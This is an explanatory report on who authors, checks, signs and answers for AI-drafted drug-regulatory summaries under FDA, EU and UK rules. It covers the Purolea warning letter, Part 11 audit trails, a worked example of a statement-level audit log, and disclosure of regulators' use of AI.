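
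A drug application to the FDA must contain a summary that gives readers "a good general understanding of the data", in about as much detail as a scientific journal would require. The FDA may pass the summary to members of its advisory committees and to officials who need to understand the application. Some people who influence the decision may therefore know the drug mainly from this summary. However, the rule doesn't require the summary to have a named author.

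The rule requires the sponsor to annotate the drug's proposed label to show which information in the application supports each statement. A sponsor could annotate the summary in the same way, although the rule doesn't require it.

### The EU's signed expert summaries

EU law requires more of the people behind the summaries. Under Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), qualified experts must have "drawn up and signed" the detailed summaries before an applicant submits them. A brief curriculum vitae sets out each expert's qualifications. The UK's official legislation archive reproduces the article in *Placing on the market*.

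Annex I to the directive also requires the experts to address the critical issues in the studies and "bring out all the data relevant for evaluation". This duty is especially useful against omissions, because an expert who signed a clinical overview that left out the liver cases could breach it even if every sentence was correct.

It is less clear whether an expert has "drawn up" a summary that a model drafted. A strict reading requires the expert to write the text. A looser reading requires the expert to control the content, which better fits companies' practice, since medical writers commonly prepare drafts for experts. The looser reading would allow a model's draft, but the expert would have to control the choice of findings. A clinician who only polished the wording of a finished draft and signed it would not have drawn up the summary on either reading.

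On 3 December 2026, the EU published new medicines legislation that includes a replacement for the directive. InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) confirms that the new directive repeals the old one. The legislation enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Article 12 should therefore matter for about two more years.

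The rule on experts appears to survive. A compromise text from February (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps it, in nearly the same words, in Article 7, headed "Expert verification". The heading suits the looser reading, because a person can verify a text that someone else wrote. But headings carry little legal weight, and the article still says "drawn up and signed". The compromise text also requires "supportive raw data" to accompany the summaries, which would give assessors another way to find what a summary left out.

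### Who signs for the regulator

US law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs, and the secretary has delegated it to the FDA commissioner. The commissioner has delegated it further to officials who hold particular posts in the agency's centres. The director of a review office usually signs the approval of a drug with a new active ingredient, and a division director signs most other approvals. Elsa can draft the approval letter, but an official must sign it.

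An order to stop a trial also has an identifiable decision-maker. Under the FDA's rules, the director of the responsible division, or someone acting for the director, issues a clinical hold and must explain it in writing within 30 days. The FDA often sends a letter confirming that a first trial may proceed, but the investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect by default without one, so no one has to sign a decision to let the trial begin. If the agency used a model to sort INDs by urgency, it could have a reviewer sign off each one that the model ranked low, so that someone was identifiably responsible for letting those trials proceed.

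Since 2007, Congress has required the FDA to publish the approval package within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, under section 505(l) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The package contains the agency's review documents and a summary review. The summary review must record the conclusions of every discipline, any critical issues, any disagreements with the company or within the review team, and how the team resolved them.

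The division and office directors add a decision document in which they state whether they agree with the summary review, and they write a separate review if they don't. The package also names the staff who took part in the decision and consented to be named, so the list may be incomplete. The statute doesn't require such a package when the FDA refuses a drug.

Section 505(l) also treats a scientific review as "the work of the reviewer". Once it is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it. This protects reviewers from managers who dislike their conclusions. It also means that a reviewer who pastes a paragraph from Elsa into a final review has made it part of their own work and can't quietly correct it later.

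The published record of a drug approval can show serious disagreement. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency's reviewers had objected that the evidence, mainly from a trial of 12 boys, did not show that the drug worked. Ellis Unger, a senior official, appealed her decision, and the commissioner let it stand. The FDA published the memos, so anyone can read who took which side and why. If every reviewer had relied on the same model's summary, they might have had fewer grounds for disagreement, and any agreement on record would have been weaker evidence for the decision.

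In the EU, authority is spread more widely. The EMA's committee for human medicines appoints one of its members as rapporteur to lead the assessment with a team of experts, and usually appoints a co-rapporteur as well. The other members rely heavily on these teams' reports. If the committee cannot reach a consensus, it adopts the majority's position, and members who disagree can attach their reasons to the committee's opinion. The European Commission then makes the legal decision. It rarely departs from the opinion, and must explain why in detail if it does.

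The official who signs for the Commission has not assessed the trial data, and many committee members have read only the reports. This division of work is sensible if the rapporteur's team has examined the sources. If a model drafted the team's report from the applicant's summary, about 30 people could vote without any of them having read the underlying evidence. The co-rapporteur's assessment offers some protection, provided the second team doesn't start from the same summary.

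In the UK, the "licensing authority" legally means the health ministers, and MHRA officials act for them. The Court of Appeal set out the principle in 1943 that officials may use a minister's power and that the law treats their decision as the minister's. If the MHRA is inclined to refuse a marketing application on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy, it must first consult an expert committee.

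In another English case, in 2005, the Court of Appeal considered how much a minister had to know before banning kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. Opponents complained that officials had told the minister too little about an expert critic. The court upheld the ban because the minister had known enough, but it rejected the argument that a minister automatically knows whatever the department's officials know. If the liver results were in a database that a model searched, a court might well reason the same way and not assume that the decision-maker had considered them.

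### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

The FDA has taken a clear position on who must answer for AI-written documents, though in a case about manufacturing. In October 2025, its investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, has a section headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

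Purolea had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. These documents set out what a product must contain and how workers should make and check it. The FDA found that the firm had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably makes an acceptable product. When they raised this, the firm said it hadn't known about the requirement. According to the letter, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

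The FDA cited two manufacturing rules in this part of the letter. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a company's quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. The agency treated Purolea's failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of this rule. It cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers production and process controls, for the missing validation.

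Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent's output or recommendations. The FDA based this demand on the two rules and on section 501(a)(2)(B) of US drug law, which treats a drug as adulterated if it isn't made according to good manufacturing practice.

The validation was missing, as the liver cases were, and only a reviewer who already knew the rules could notice its absence. The authorised human therefore needs competence as well as a title. The FDA doesn't say what Purolea asked the agent, so a poor question may have contributed to the failure.

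The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the FDA's warning letter to Purolea is believed to be the agency's first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing violation. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an attorney's view that the action doesn't mean the agency opposes AI. The letter supports this view, since the FDA allowed Purolea to use AI again if a person cleared the results.

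The case is only an analogy for trial evidence. The rules in the letter cover drug manufacturing and require every manufacturer to have a quality unit that can reject a procedure. No US rule requires a sponsor to have a similar unit that can reject an evidence summary before a phase 3 decision. A quality unit can also check many specifications against a written standard, but no standard lists every finding an executive needs to see.

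Purolea was also an extreme case. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing their batch records. The FDA considered its shingles and genital herpes products unapproved new drugs. The agency would probably have sent a warning letter even if the firm had never used AI. Because Purolea had done so little checking, the FDA didn't need to explain how thorough an adequate review must be. A well-run sponsor whose physician had spent three hours on the liver results therefore couldn't tell from the letter whether that was enough.

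The FDA didn't accept Purolea's excuse that its AI agent had not mentioned a legal requirement, so a trial sponsor should not expect the FDA to excuse a missed safety finding because a model's summary omitted it.

### Writing, checking, approving and answering for a summary

A signature can mean that a person wrote a text, checked it, approved it or accepts responsibility for it. US rules on electronic signatures require the record to show which meaning applies. When a model writes the draft, a company has to be especially clear about this, because readers may assume that the signatory did work that no person did.

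| Role | What the person does | Who does it in the invented example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Chooses the findings and the wording | A medical writer who adopts the model's draft | Nobody can explain why the liver cases are missing |
| Review | Compares the draft with the sources | A physician and two other checkers | Each assumes that another looked for omissions |
| Approval | Accepts, changes or rejects the result | The executive | The executive takes a signature as proof of a full check |
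| Accountability | Answers for the consequences | The executive inside the company, and the sponsor before the FDA | The company blames the software or a junior checker |

The summary should have a human author even if the model wrote nearly every word. The author doesn't need to have written the sentences, but must be able to explain why each important finding was included and why others were left out. If the medical writer can say only that the model omitted a finding, the summary has no author in the sense that matters for a drug decision.

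Reviewers should sign for the specific work they did. "I compared all 200 statements with their sources" is more useful to an executive than "Reviewed", which could mean the same thing or only that someone read the draft. A checker who compared the statements but didn't search for omissions should say so, since the executive may otherwise think that somebody has searched the laboratory results.

Companies can also hold the wrong person accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A junior reviewer who gets one afternoon to check a 200-statement draft is in this position. The manager who set the deadline had more control over the result, so the manager should answer for it too.

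### A test for real authority

A named decision-maker has real authority over a model's summary only if they have the power to reject it, access to its sources, and the competence and time to judge those sources. They should also give written reasons, so that others can see whether they used that authority.

The power to reject has to exist in practice. An executive may formally be free to refuse a draft, but if the company has already booked the trial sites and announced a start date, refusing could damage the executive's career. One way to check is to ask what would happen after a refusal. The power is probably real if somebody would correct the summary and the committee would meet again a week later, but if nobody knows what would happen, the company has planned only for approval.

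Access means the decision-maker can open the relevant table during the meeting, without filing a request or knowing a special search language. Competence means understanding what the table implies, or having someone in the room who does. The decision-maker also needs enough time to ask a question, get an answer and change the decision.

Written reasons should cite evidence and address the strongest point against the decision. "The benefits outweigh the risks" is too general, because it would fit almost any approved drug. The decision-maker should also work out the reasons personally, because a model can produce a convincing paragraph for either choice.

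Requiring the person who decides to read all the evidence would disqualify most senior officials. An FDA office director doesn't read every page of an application, and directors relied on staff summaries long before language models existed. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a claim that the agriculture secretary had set rates for livestock sales without hearing or reading the evidence. The court held that "the one who decides must hear," but it allowed "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse the evidence first. The case was about a formal hearing and doesn't bind a drug company, but its distinction between preparing the evidence and making the decision is a good one.

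A decision-maker can leave much of the reading to other people, as long as they have read the sources and can answer questions about them. An FDA director can ask a reviewer, who has signed the judgement, why a liver result didn't seem important. If a model does the reading and nobody checks it, the director has no such person to ask. Competent staff can supply access, expertise and time, but the decision-maker must personally be able to say no and must give the reasons.

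The table applies the test to the executive in the invented example, first with only the model's summary and then after the 15-hour check from the previous section. The added details are also invented.

| Condition | Ten-page summary and one hour | After the 15-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| Power to reject | On paper, but the trial sites are booked for next month | The executive can postpone the decision by two weeks |
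| Access to sources | None in practice | The liver table is attached, and the trial files are open to the executive |
| Competence | A business background, with nobody to ask | The physician attends and answers questions |
| Time | Enough to read the summary twice | Enough to read the key tables and question the physician |
| Written reasons | "Approved" | A paragraph on the liver cases and how phase 3 will monitor them |

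An executive who sees only the summary has little real authority. They can legally say no, but they have no way of knowing when they should.

After the check, the executive knows about the liver cases and can choose to add liver tests, lower the dose or wait for more data. Any of these could turn out badly, but the decision would be the executive's own, and a colleague could challenge the reasons for it.

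At an assumed €150 an hour, the check's 15 hours of work cost €2,250, or about 0.001% of the €200 million that phase 3 costs in the earlier example. Delay is a more serious objection than cost, especially when patients are waiting for a treatment. But the check need not add more than a few days, because the longest task takes 10 hours and the other checkers can work at the same time.

If a committee makes the decision, the company should still name one person who can stop the trial from going ahead. Otherwise, each member may assume that another has looked at the safety tables. Members who disagree should be able to attach their reasons to the minutes, as members of the EMA's committee can attach theirs to an opinion. A physician outvoted on liver testing would then leave a written warning for whoever reviews the first phase 3 results.

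## Keeping an audit trail that others can follow

Suppose the sponsor in the invented example starts phase 3 with extra liver tests, and two years later a patient's liver fails. An inspector will want to know what the executive read before approving the trial, who checked it and what they changed. By then the medical writer may have left the company and the vendor may have withdrawn the model, so the inspector will depend on the audit trail.

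### Part 11 and the sponsor's records

Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets the US rules on electronic records and signatures. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, if the sponsor keeps them electronically, and to electronic records that a sponsor submits to the FDA under drug law. It therefore covers a clinical study report in a marketing application. It probably doesn't cover the briefing an executive reads before approving phase 3, because no FDA rule requires the company to write one.

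For the records it covers, Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that logs the time of each of the "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide what was recorded before. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself, and the FDA may inspect and copy it. This text was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*.

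A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out and attach it to another document by ordinary means. Each signature belongs to one person, and only that person may use it. A company therefore can't issue a signature to a language model or let software apply an executive's signature when a deadline passes.

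IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2026) explains that the FDA has decided not to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying for now. The decision does not cover the signature rules, and other FDA rules that require records still apply. A sponsor with a poor audit trail may therefore escape a citation under Part 11, but will still struggle to tell an inspector who changed a number in a study report.

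US trial rules generally require a sponsor to keep its records for two years after the drug's approval or, if the FDA doesn't approve it, two years after the sponsor stops supplying it for trials and tells the agency. The EU requires 25 years (PQE Group, *EMA publishes guideline on computerized systems and electronic data in clinical trials*). A company that runs one trial for both markets has to plan for 25 years, far longer than vendors are likely to keep today's models running.

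### What the trial standards add

The current international standard for running trials is E6(R3), from ICH, a council in which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical guidelines. According to the CRC Toolkit, it took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, and the FDA published it as final guidance on 9 September 2025.

Under E6(R3), the sponsor should be able to trace how it transformed the data during processing and analysis. It should keep the programming records for any result in a trial report, including the quality checks. Each output should be traceable to the program that produced it, carry a date and time, and be protected against changes. These rules let an inspector follow a number from a patient's record to a finished table. They are less clear about the next step, when a person or a model turns the table into a sentence.

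Other parts of the standard fit language models surprisingly well. Corrections to data should be attributable to "the person or computerised system" that made them, so a log can name the model instead of crediting its work to the writer. The logs should stay enabled, and people have to be able to interpret them. The sponsor should also keep a list of a trial's important computer systems, with each system's use, validation status and the person responsible for it. A model that drafts the study report arguably belongs on that list.

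The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) is more detailed. It states that an audit trail should show the old and new values, who made the change, when and, where applicable, why. The trail should record changes field by field, not page by page. For an evidence summary, the natural equivalent is statement by statement, so a version history that records only "J. Brandt edited this document at 14:31" would not be enough. The guideline also states that altering a signed document should make the signature visibly invalid, and that inspectors should get direct, read-only access to the systems.

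This guideline covers uses of AI in trials, such as recruiting participants and coding side effects, but leaves any requirements specific to AI to a possible future annex. The general rules arguably apply to drafting already, because the guideline also covers sponsors' systems for "analysing or reporting data relevant to the clinical trial". Under one of these rules, an extract for internal reporting doesn't need its own audit trail, but the database should log that somebody made it. If a team exports laboratory results for a model to summarise, an inspector should at least be able to find the export.

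Using a vendor's model doesn't transfer these duties to the vendor. In a notice, the European Medicines Agency allows sponsors to rely on a vendor's own testing documents if they have assessed the testing as adequate, though they may still have to do more, depending on the risk.

### The revision of Annex 11

Annex 11 covers computer systems in EU drug manufacturing. Like draft Annex 22, it doesn't apply to trial evidence, but companies often use one set of computer procedures for both manufacturing and trials. Under the version in force, which dates from 2011, manufacturers need only consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment.

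PIC/S's July 2025 draft of *Annex 11* is much stricter. The system would have to record who changed what and when, and prompt the user for a reason whenever a value changes. Nobody could edit the audit trail. Someone who did not do the work would review the trail, concentrating on the riskiest entries because reading all of them may not be effective. Contracts with service providers would have to cover how new versions are released and whether the company can test them first, which would help when a vendor updates a model.

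The draft has one weakness when applied to language models. Its audit trail logs "all manual user interactions", which would include the writer's prompt and later edits but, if read literally, not the passages the software retrieved or the text the model produced.

The EU consulted on Annex 11, Annex 22 and a revised chapter on documentation until 7 October 2025 (GMP Publishing, *EU GMP Guide*). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that regulators had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 by April 2026 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. The target for all three documents was the last quarter of 2026, according to a news item on the inspectors' work plan (GMP Publishing, *EMA*). Regulators have since moved Annex 22 to early 2027. They are revising the documents in parallel, so Annex 11 may well be late too.

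### The FDA's own file

Section 10.70 of title 21, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the FDA to document every significant decision it makes. The employees who handle a matter must make sure its administrative file is complete. The file must contain the basis for the decision, including reviews, memos, consultants' opinions and minutes of meetings. It must also contain individual employees' recommendations, and show any significant disagreements and how the agency resolved them. Anyone working on the matter may add a memo with their own view.

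The author must date and sign each document. Once it is complete, nobody may alter or remove it, and any revision goes into a new document.

A digest from Elsa fits awkwardly into this system because no person wrote it. If a reviewer pastes it into a signed review, it enters the file under the reviewer's name. If the reviewer reads it and forms an opinion without saving it, the file may contain no sign of it. When the reviewer goes on to read the evidence, that evidence is the basis for the decision, and the digest is arguably no more a record than a search in a library catalogue. But a reviewer who read only the digest based the opinion on it, so it belongs in the file.

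Under section 10.70, documents that employees prepare but leave out of the file have "no status or effect". An official therefore can't defend a refusal by producing an unfiled Elsa digest, although the digest could still have influenced the refusal.

Another provision requires that employees receive any document that records their views but was written by someone else. This gives some protection against a model's mistakes. Suppose Elsa drafts a memo stating that the statistician had no concerns about the liver results, when the statistician had several. The statistician should get a copy and can then put a correction in the file.

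### Are prompts, passages and drafts records?

Part 11's definition of an electronic record is broad enough to include almost any digital text, so a prompt qualifies. But the definition doesn't require anyone to keep the prompt. That requirement has to come from another rule, and the older rules do not mention prompts.

The argument for keeping prompts and drafts is that the writer's prompt is an "operator entry" that helped to create the report. The European Medicines Agency's guideline also treats metadata, the information that gives data its context, as an integral part of the original record. The argument against is that companies have never had to keep every note and unfinished sentence behind a study report. On this view, the model's draft is working material until a person adopts it.

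Which records to keep depends on what the model did. If it counted patients or decided which side effects to group together, it did the work of a statistical program, and E6(R3) calls for sponsors to keep the programming records behind reported results. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are the prompt, the model version and the retrieved passages. If the model only turned one row of a finished table into a sentence, keeping the table and the final sentence is probably enough.

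The log should show how many drafts the writer generated, even if the company deletes most of the texts. Otherwise, a writer under pressure who wants a reassuring summary could generate several drafts and submit the most favourable one, and the remaining records would look normal. For example, if a model omits the liver findings from one draft in five, a writer who generates five drafts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one without them.

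The table separates what the rules require from what is only sensible.

| Item | Study report sent to the FDA | Sponsor's internal briefing | FDA reviewer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Required | Good practice | Required |
| Log of changes | Required by Part 11, but the FDA isn't enforcing this | Good practice | Good practice before signing; no changes allowed afterwards |
| Signature | Required; an electronic one must state its meaning | Good practice | Required |
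| Disagreements | Good practice | Good practice | Required if significant |
| Prompt, model version and retrieved passages | Unclear; the case is stronger if the model analysed data | Good practice | Unclear |
| Discarded drafts | Probably not required | Good practice to log the number | Unclear |

The column for the internal briefing lists no requirements, even though this document could lead a company to move a harmful drug into phase 3. A company that does only what the law requires could keep perfect records of its study report without recording what its executive read.

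### Auditing a run that nobody can repeat

A language model's work can be audited even though the model may write a different text each time. The European Medicines Agency defines an audit trail as a record that "allows reconstruction of the events", which means establishing what happened, not repeating it. A human medical writer wouldn't produce the same report twice either, and inspectors have always worked from the drafts, sources and signatures.

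Part 11's requirement to validate systems for "consistent intended performance" is harder to satisfy. If it means identical output, many uses of language models don't meet it. A company could reasonably interpret it as performance within set limits and show, for example, that the model includes at least 95% of the important safety findings across repeated runs.

An inspector can still repeat the run to test what the model tends to do. Suppose the saved draft omits the liver findings, and the inspector runs the same prompt on the same files 30 times. If six of the new drafts also omit them, the original omission was probably an ordinary failure of the model. If none does, a failure rate of one in five is very unlikely, because at that rate all 30 drafts would include the findings only about 0.1% of the time. The inspector would then ask whether somebody had edited the draft or the vendor had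 changed the model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can rule out a change in the model by archiving a copy.

### A sample record for one statement

The summary and names in this example are invented, and the file fingerprints are shortened. Half of the trial's 240 patients took the drug and half took a placebo. One of the four wrong statements in the summary is about nausea.

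| Time (UTC) | Who or what | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 08:50 | K. Weiss, data manager | Exports the side-effects table from the locked database; fingerprint 7c41 |
| 2 March, 09:12 | J. Brandt, medical writer | Sends prompt 17, which asks for the rate of nausea in each group |
| 2 March, 09:12 | Search software | Returns row 42: nausea in 22 of 120 patients on the drug (18%) and 14 of 120 on placebo (12%) |
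| 2 March, 09:13 | Language model, with exact version | Drafts statement 57, "Nausea affected 12% of patients on the drug", citing row 42 |
| 4 March, 14:31 | R. Hughes, statistician | Changes 12% to 18%; reason: "Draft gave the placebo rate"; old text kept |
| 4 March, 17:05 | R. Hughes | Signs version 3 as reviewer: "Compared the draft's 200 statements with their sources" |
| 5 March, 10:20 | J. Brandt | Signs version 3 as author |
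| 6 March, 16:40 | T. Salis, executive | Signs version 3 as approver; fingerprint b90e |

An inspector could trace statement 57 to row 42. Using the programming records that E6(R3) calls for, the inspector could then find the program that counted the 22 patients, and from there each patient's data. Recalculating the fingerprints would show whether anyone had since altered the table or the summary. The inspector could also see that the model made the mistake, that Hughes corrected it and that Salis approved the corrected version.

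The times in the log are also evidence, since checking all 200 statements should take about 10 hours. If Hughes had marked them all as checked within 25 minutes, or 7.5 seconds each, the inspector would have good reason to doubt the signature. The FDA faulted Purolea for failing to review what its AI agents wrote, and a company facing the same accusation would want to be able to show entries like Hughes's correction.

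However, the inspector could not find out why the model chose the placebo figure. The log doesn't show whether Hughes looked at row 42 before or after reading the draft, unless the software also records when people open files. The log also can't show whether Salis understood the summary, or whether Brandt first tried the wording in a chatbot on a private phone.

Neither this record nor those of the other 199 statements would include the three patients with raised liver enzymes, because the draft never mentioned them. The company needs a separate entry for omissions. Before opening the draft, the physician saves a list of the findings that the executive must know about, along with the results of the liver query. After reading the draft, the physician marks the liver findings as missing and adds them as statement 201. The timestamps would show that the physician made the list before seeing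 the draft.

### What sponsors and regulators disclose

No FDA rule requires a sponsor to disclose that a language model drafted part of an application. The credibility report described in the FDA's draft guidance would reveal some uses, but the guidance is not binding. European regulators had no position on disclosure in February 2026.

US rules let FDA officers see and copy any records relating to a trial, and a sponsor that knowingly gives a federal agency a false answer can be committing a crime. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* advises companies that use AI in FDA documents to record human review, check sources and track versions, so that they can explain the content if the agency asks. The advice is sound, though law firms do sell this kind of advice.

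A useful disclosure could be one paragraph that names the model, the sections it drafted, the people who checked them and what they checked them against. If disclosure is voluntary, reviewers might trust an honest company's application less than that of a competitor who used the same tool and did not disclose it. Requiring disclosure from every applicant would remove this disadvantage.

The FDA gives the public general information about its own use of AI. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee in April 2026 that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells. Officials said in May that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but would not rule this out in the future. White House policy also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. A sponsor can't learn from any of this whether a reviewer used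 Elsa on its application, and the law on approval packages doesn't require the FDA to disclose it.

Tala Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that if the FDA explained how its reviewers use AI, a sponsor could label its data to help both the reviewer and the AI assistant. She expects the agency to become more open, but only if someone in its leadership wants that.

### Disputing a review

Suppose the FDA writes to the sponsor that 13 patients in the phase 2 trial had dangerously raised liver enzymes. In fact, three patients had 13 raised results between them. The sponsor suspects that Elsa counted results instead of patients.

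The sponsor would do best not to mention Elsa, because it probably can't prove that a model made the mistake and doesn't need to. It can send the review division the 13 rows with the patient numbers marked and ask for a recount. Turow likewise advises companies to check the agency's letters for accuracy and consistency, and to challenge conclusions that good evidence doesn't support. If the FDA has put the trial on hold over this issue, it must answer the sponsor's complete response within 30 days.

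If the division refuses, the sponsor can appeal. Lexaris' *21 CFR Part 10* lists procedures for reconsideration, internal review and court review. In an internal review, a supervisor normally decides from the existing file, and new information goes back first to the level that made the original decision. The liver data were already in the application, so the supervisor can look at them. For drug applications, the FDA aims to answer most formal appeals within 30 days.

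An omission is harder to dispute. If the FDA's review doesn't mention a study that supports the drug, the sponsor can't tell whether the reviewer judged it weak or Elsa's search missed it. The supervisor could find out from the search log, if the agency has kept it and the supervisor thinks to look. The sponsor should ask whether the reviewer considered the study and, if so, why it did not affect the conclusion.

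In the EU, a company can ask the EMA's committee to re-examine a negative opinion. The committee appoints a different rapporteur but considers only the data that were available the first time. This works well for catching a model's error, as long as the new team reads the application itself and not just the first team's summary.

### What courts and information requests can reach

A company can ask a US appeals court to overturn a formal refusal to approve its drug. Few cases get that far, because the FDA usually sends a letter listing the problems and most companies try to fix them. The court reviews the FDA's record and accepts the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. If the refusal depended on a count of 13 patients but the record shows three, the court could send the decision back even if it never learned that a model had miscounted. If the FDA had also found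 that the drug didn't work, the wrong count would probably make no difference.

Judges are reluctant to look beyond an agency's record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a later stage of the livestock case, the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the agriculture secretary in court about how he had studied the evidence. Agencies normally leave internal deliberations out of the record, and courts usually accept this unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. The rules are stricter for some formal FDA hearings, such as one on ending a sponsor's permission to test a drug. Section 16.95, which CustomsMobile reproduces, makes the hearing record the only basis for the decision. A model's digest outside that record can't legally support the decision, and the sponsor may never see it.

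Outsiders might also be able to get Elsa's output through the Freedom of Information Act. FDA officials have said that the agency doesn't share the output externally without explicit statutory authority. But the Act is a statute that requires disclosure, so whether the FDA must release the output depends on the Act's exemptions. One exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and another protects internal deliberation before a decision.

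The closest precedent is *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974). A company asked for summaries of hearing evidence that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency had written for the agency's head, who was deciding whether to ban the pesticide DDT. The evidence was already public, but a federal appeals court let the agency withhold the summaries because the staff had used their judgement in choosing what to include, and that choice was part of the deliberation.

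The FDA could use the same argument for an Elsa digest. A requester could reply that the court was protecting the judgement of staff, whereas here a model selected the facts. The exemption exists so that employees can speak frankly, and disclosure won't change what a model writes. Since 2016, an agency withholding a document has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. These arguments are good for releasing the digest but weaker for the prompts, which can reveal a reviewer's concerns. If the final decision expressly adopts the digest, the protection for deliberation normally no longer applies.

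The FDA also uses AI to answer such requests. Turow reports that the software redacts confidential business information with 98% accuracy, according to officials, and that Elsa helps determine whether a request comes from the company concerned or from someone else. If 98% is the share of confidential passages that the software hides, a release with 500 such passages would expose 10 unless a person caught them.

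A sponsor's records are easier to obtain through the courts. When injured patients sue a drug company in the US, the company generally has to hand over relevant internal documents, which could include prompts and discarded drafts. Some lawyers will therefore advise companies to keep as few records as the law allows. This is risky, because a company without records can't show that its physician checked the liver results, and it can be penalised for deleting documents once a lawsuit is foreseeable.

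### How much should be open?

The main argument for openness is that people outside the agency are often best able to find a model's mistakes. The sponsor knows its own trial better than any reviewer and would immediately notice if a summary reported 13 patients instead of 3. Independent researchers could look for errors that recur across many reviews. Patients also have an interest in knowing how a regulator reached its decision.

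Full disclosure would do damage, though. A search log might contain passages from a competitor's confidential file. Reviewers who expected to see their prompts published might stop asking naive or awkward questions, which are often useful. Companies could also study the logs to learn how to word an unwelcome finding so that the search software ranks it low.

ICH faced a similar problem with sponsors' internal audits of their trials. It advises regulators not to ask for the audit reports routinely, so that auditors stay independent and candid. Regulators may still ask when they suspect serious violations or during legal proceedings. The same compromise would work for a regulator's use of language models. Each review would state in a sentence or two whether the reviewer used a model and for what. The agency would keep the prompts, retrieved passages and drafts, but not publish them.

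If a sponsor identified a specific error or a missing study, an official outside the original review team would open the log and tell the sponsor in writing what had happened, leaving out other companies' data. The sponsor would get an answer without seeing the reviewer's private questions. This works only if the agency keeps the logs for at least as long as a sponsor can appeal, and section 10.70 does not clearly require the agency to keep them at all.
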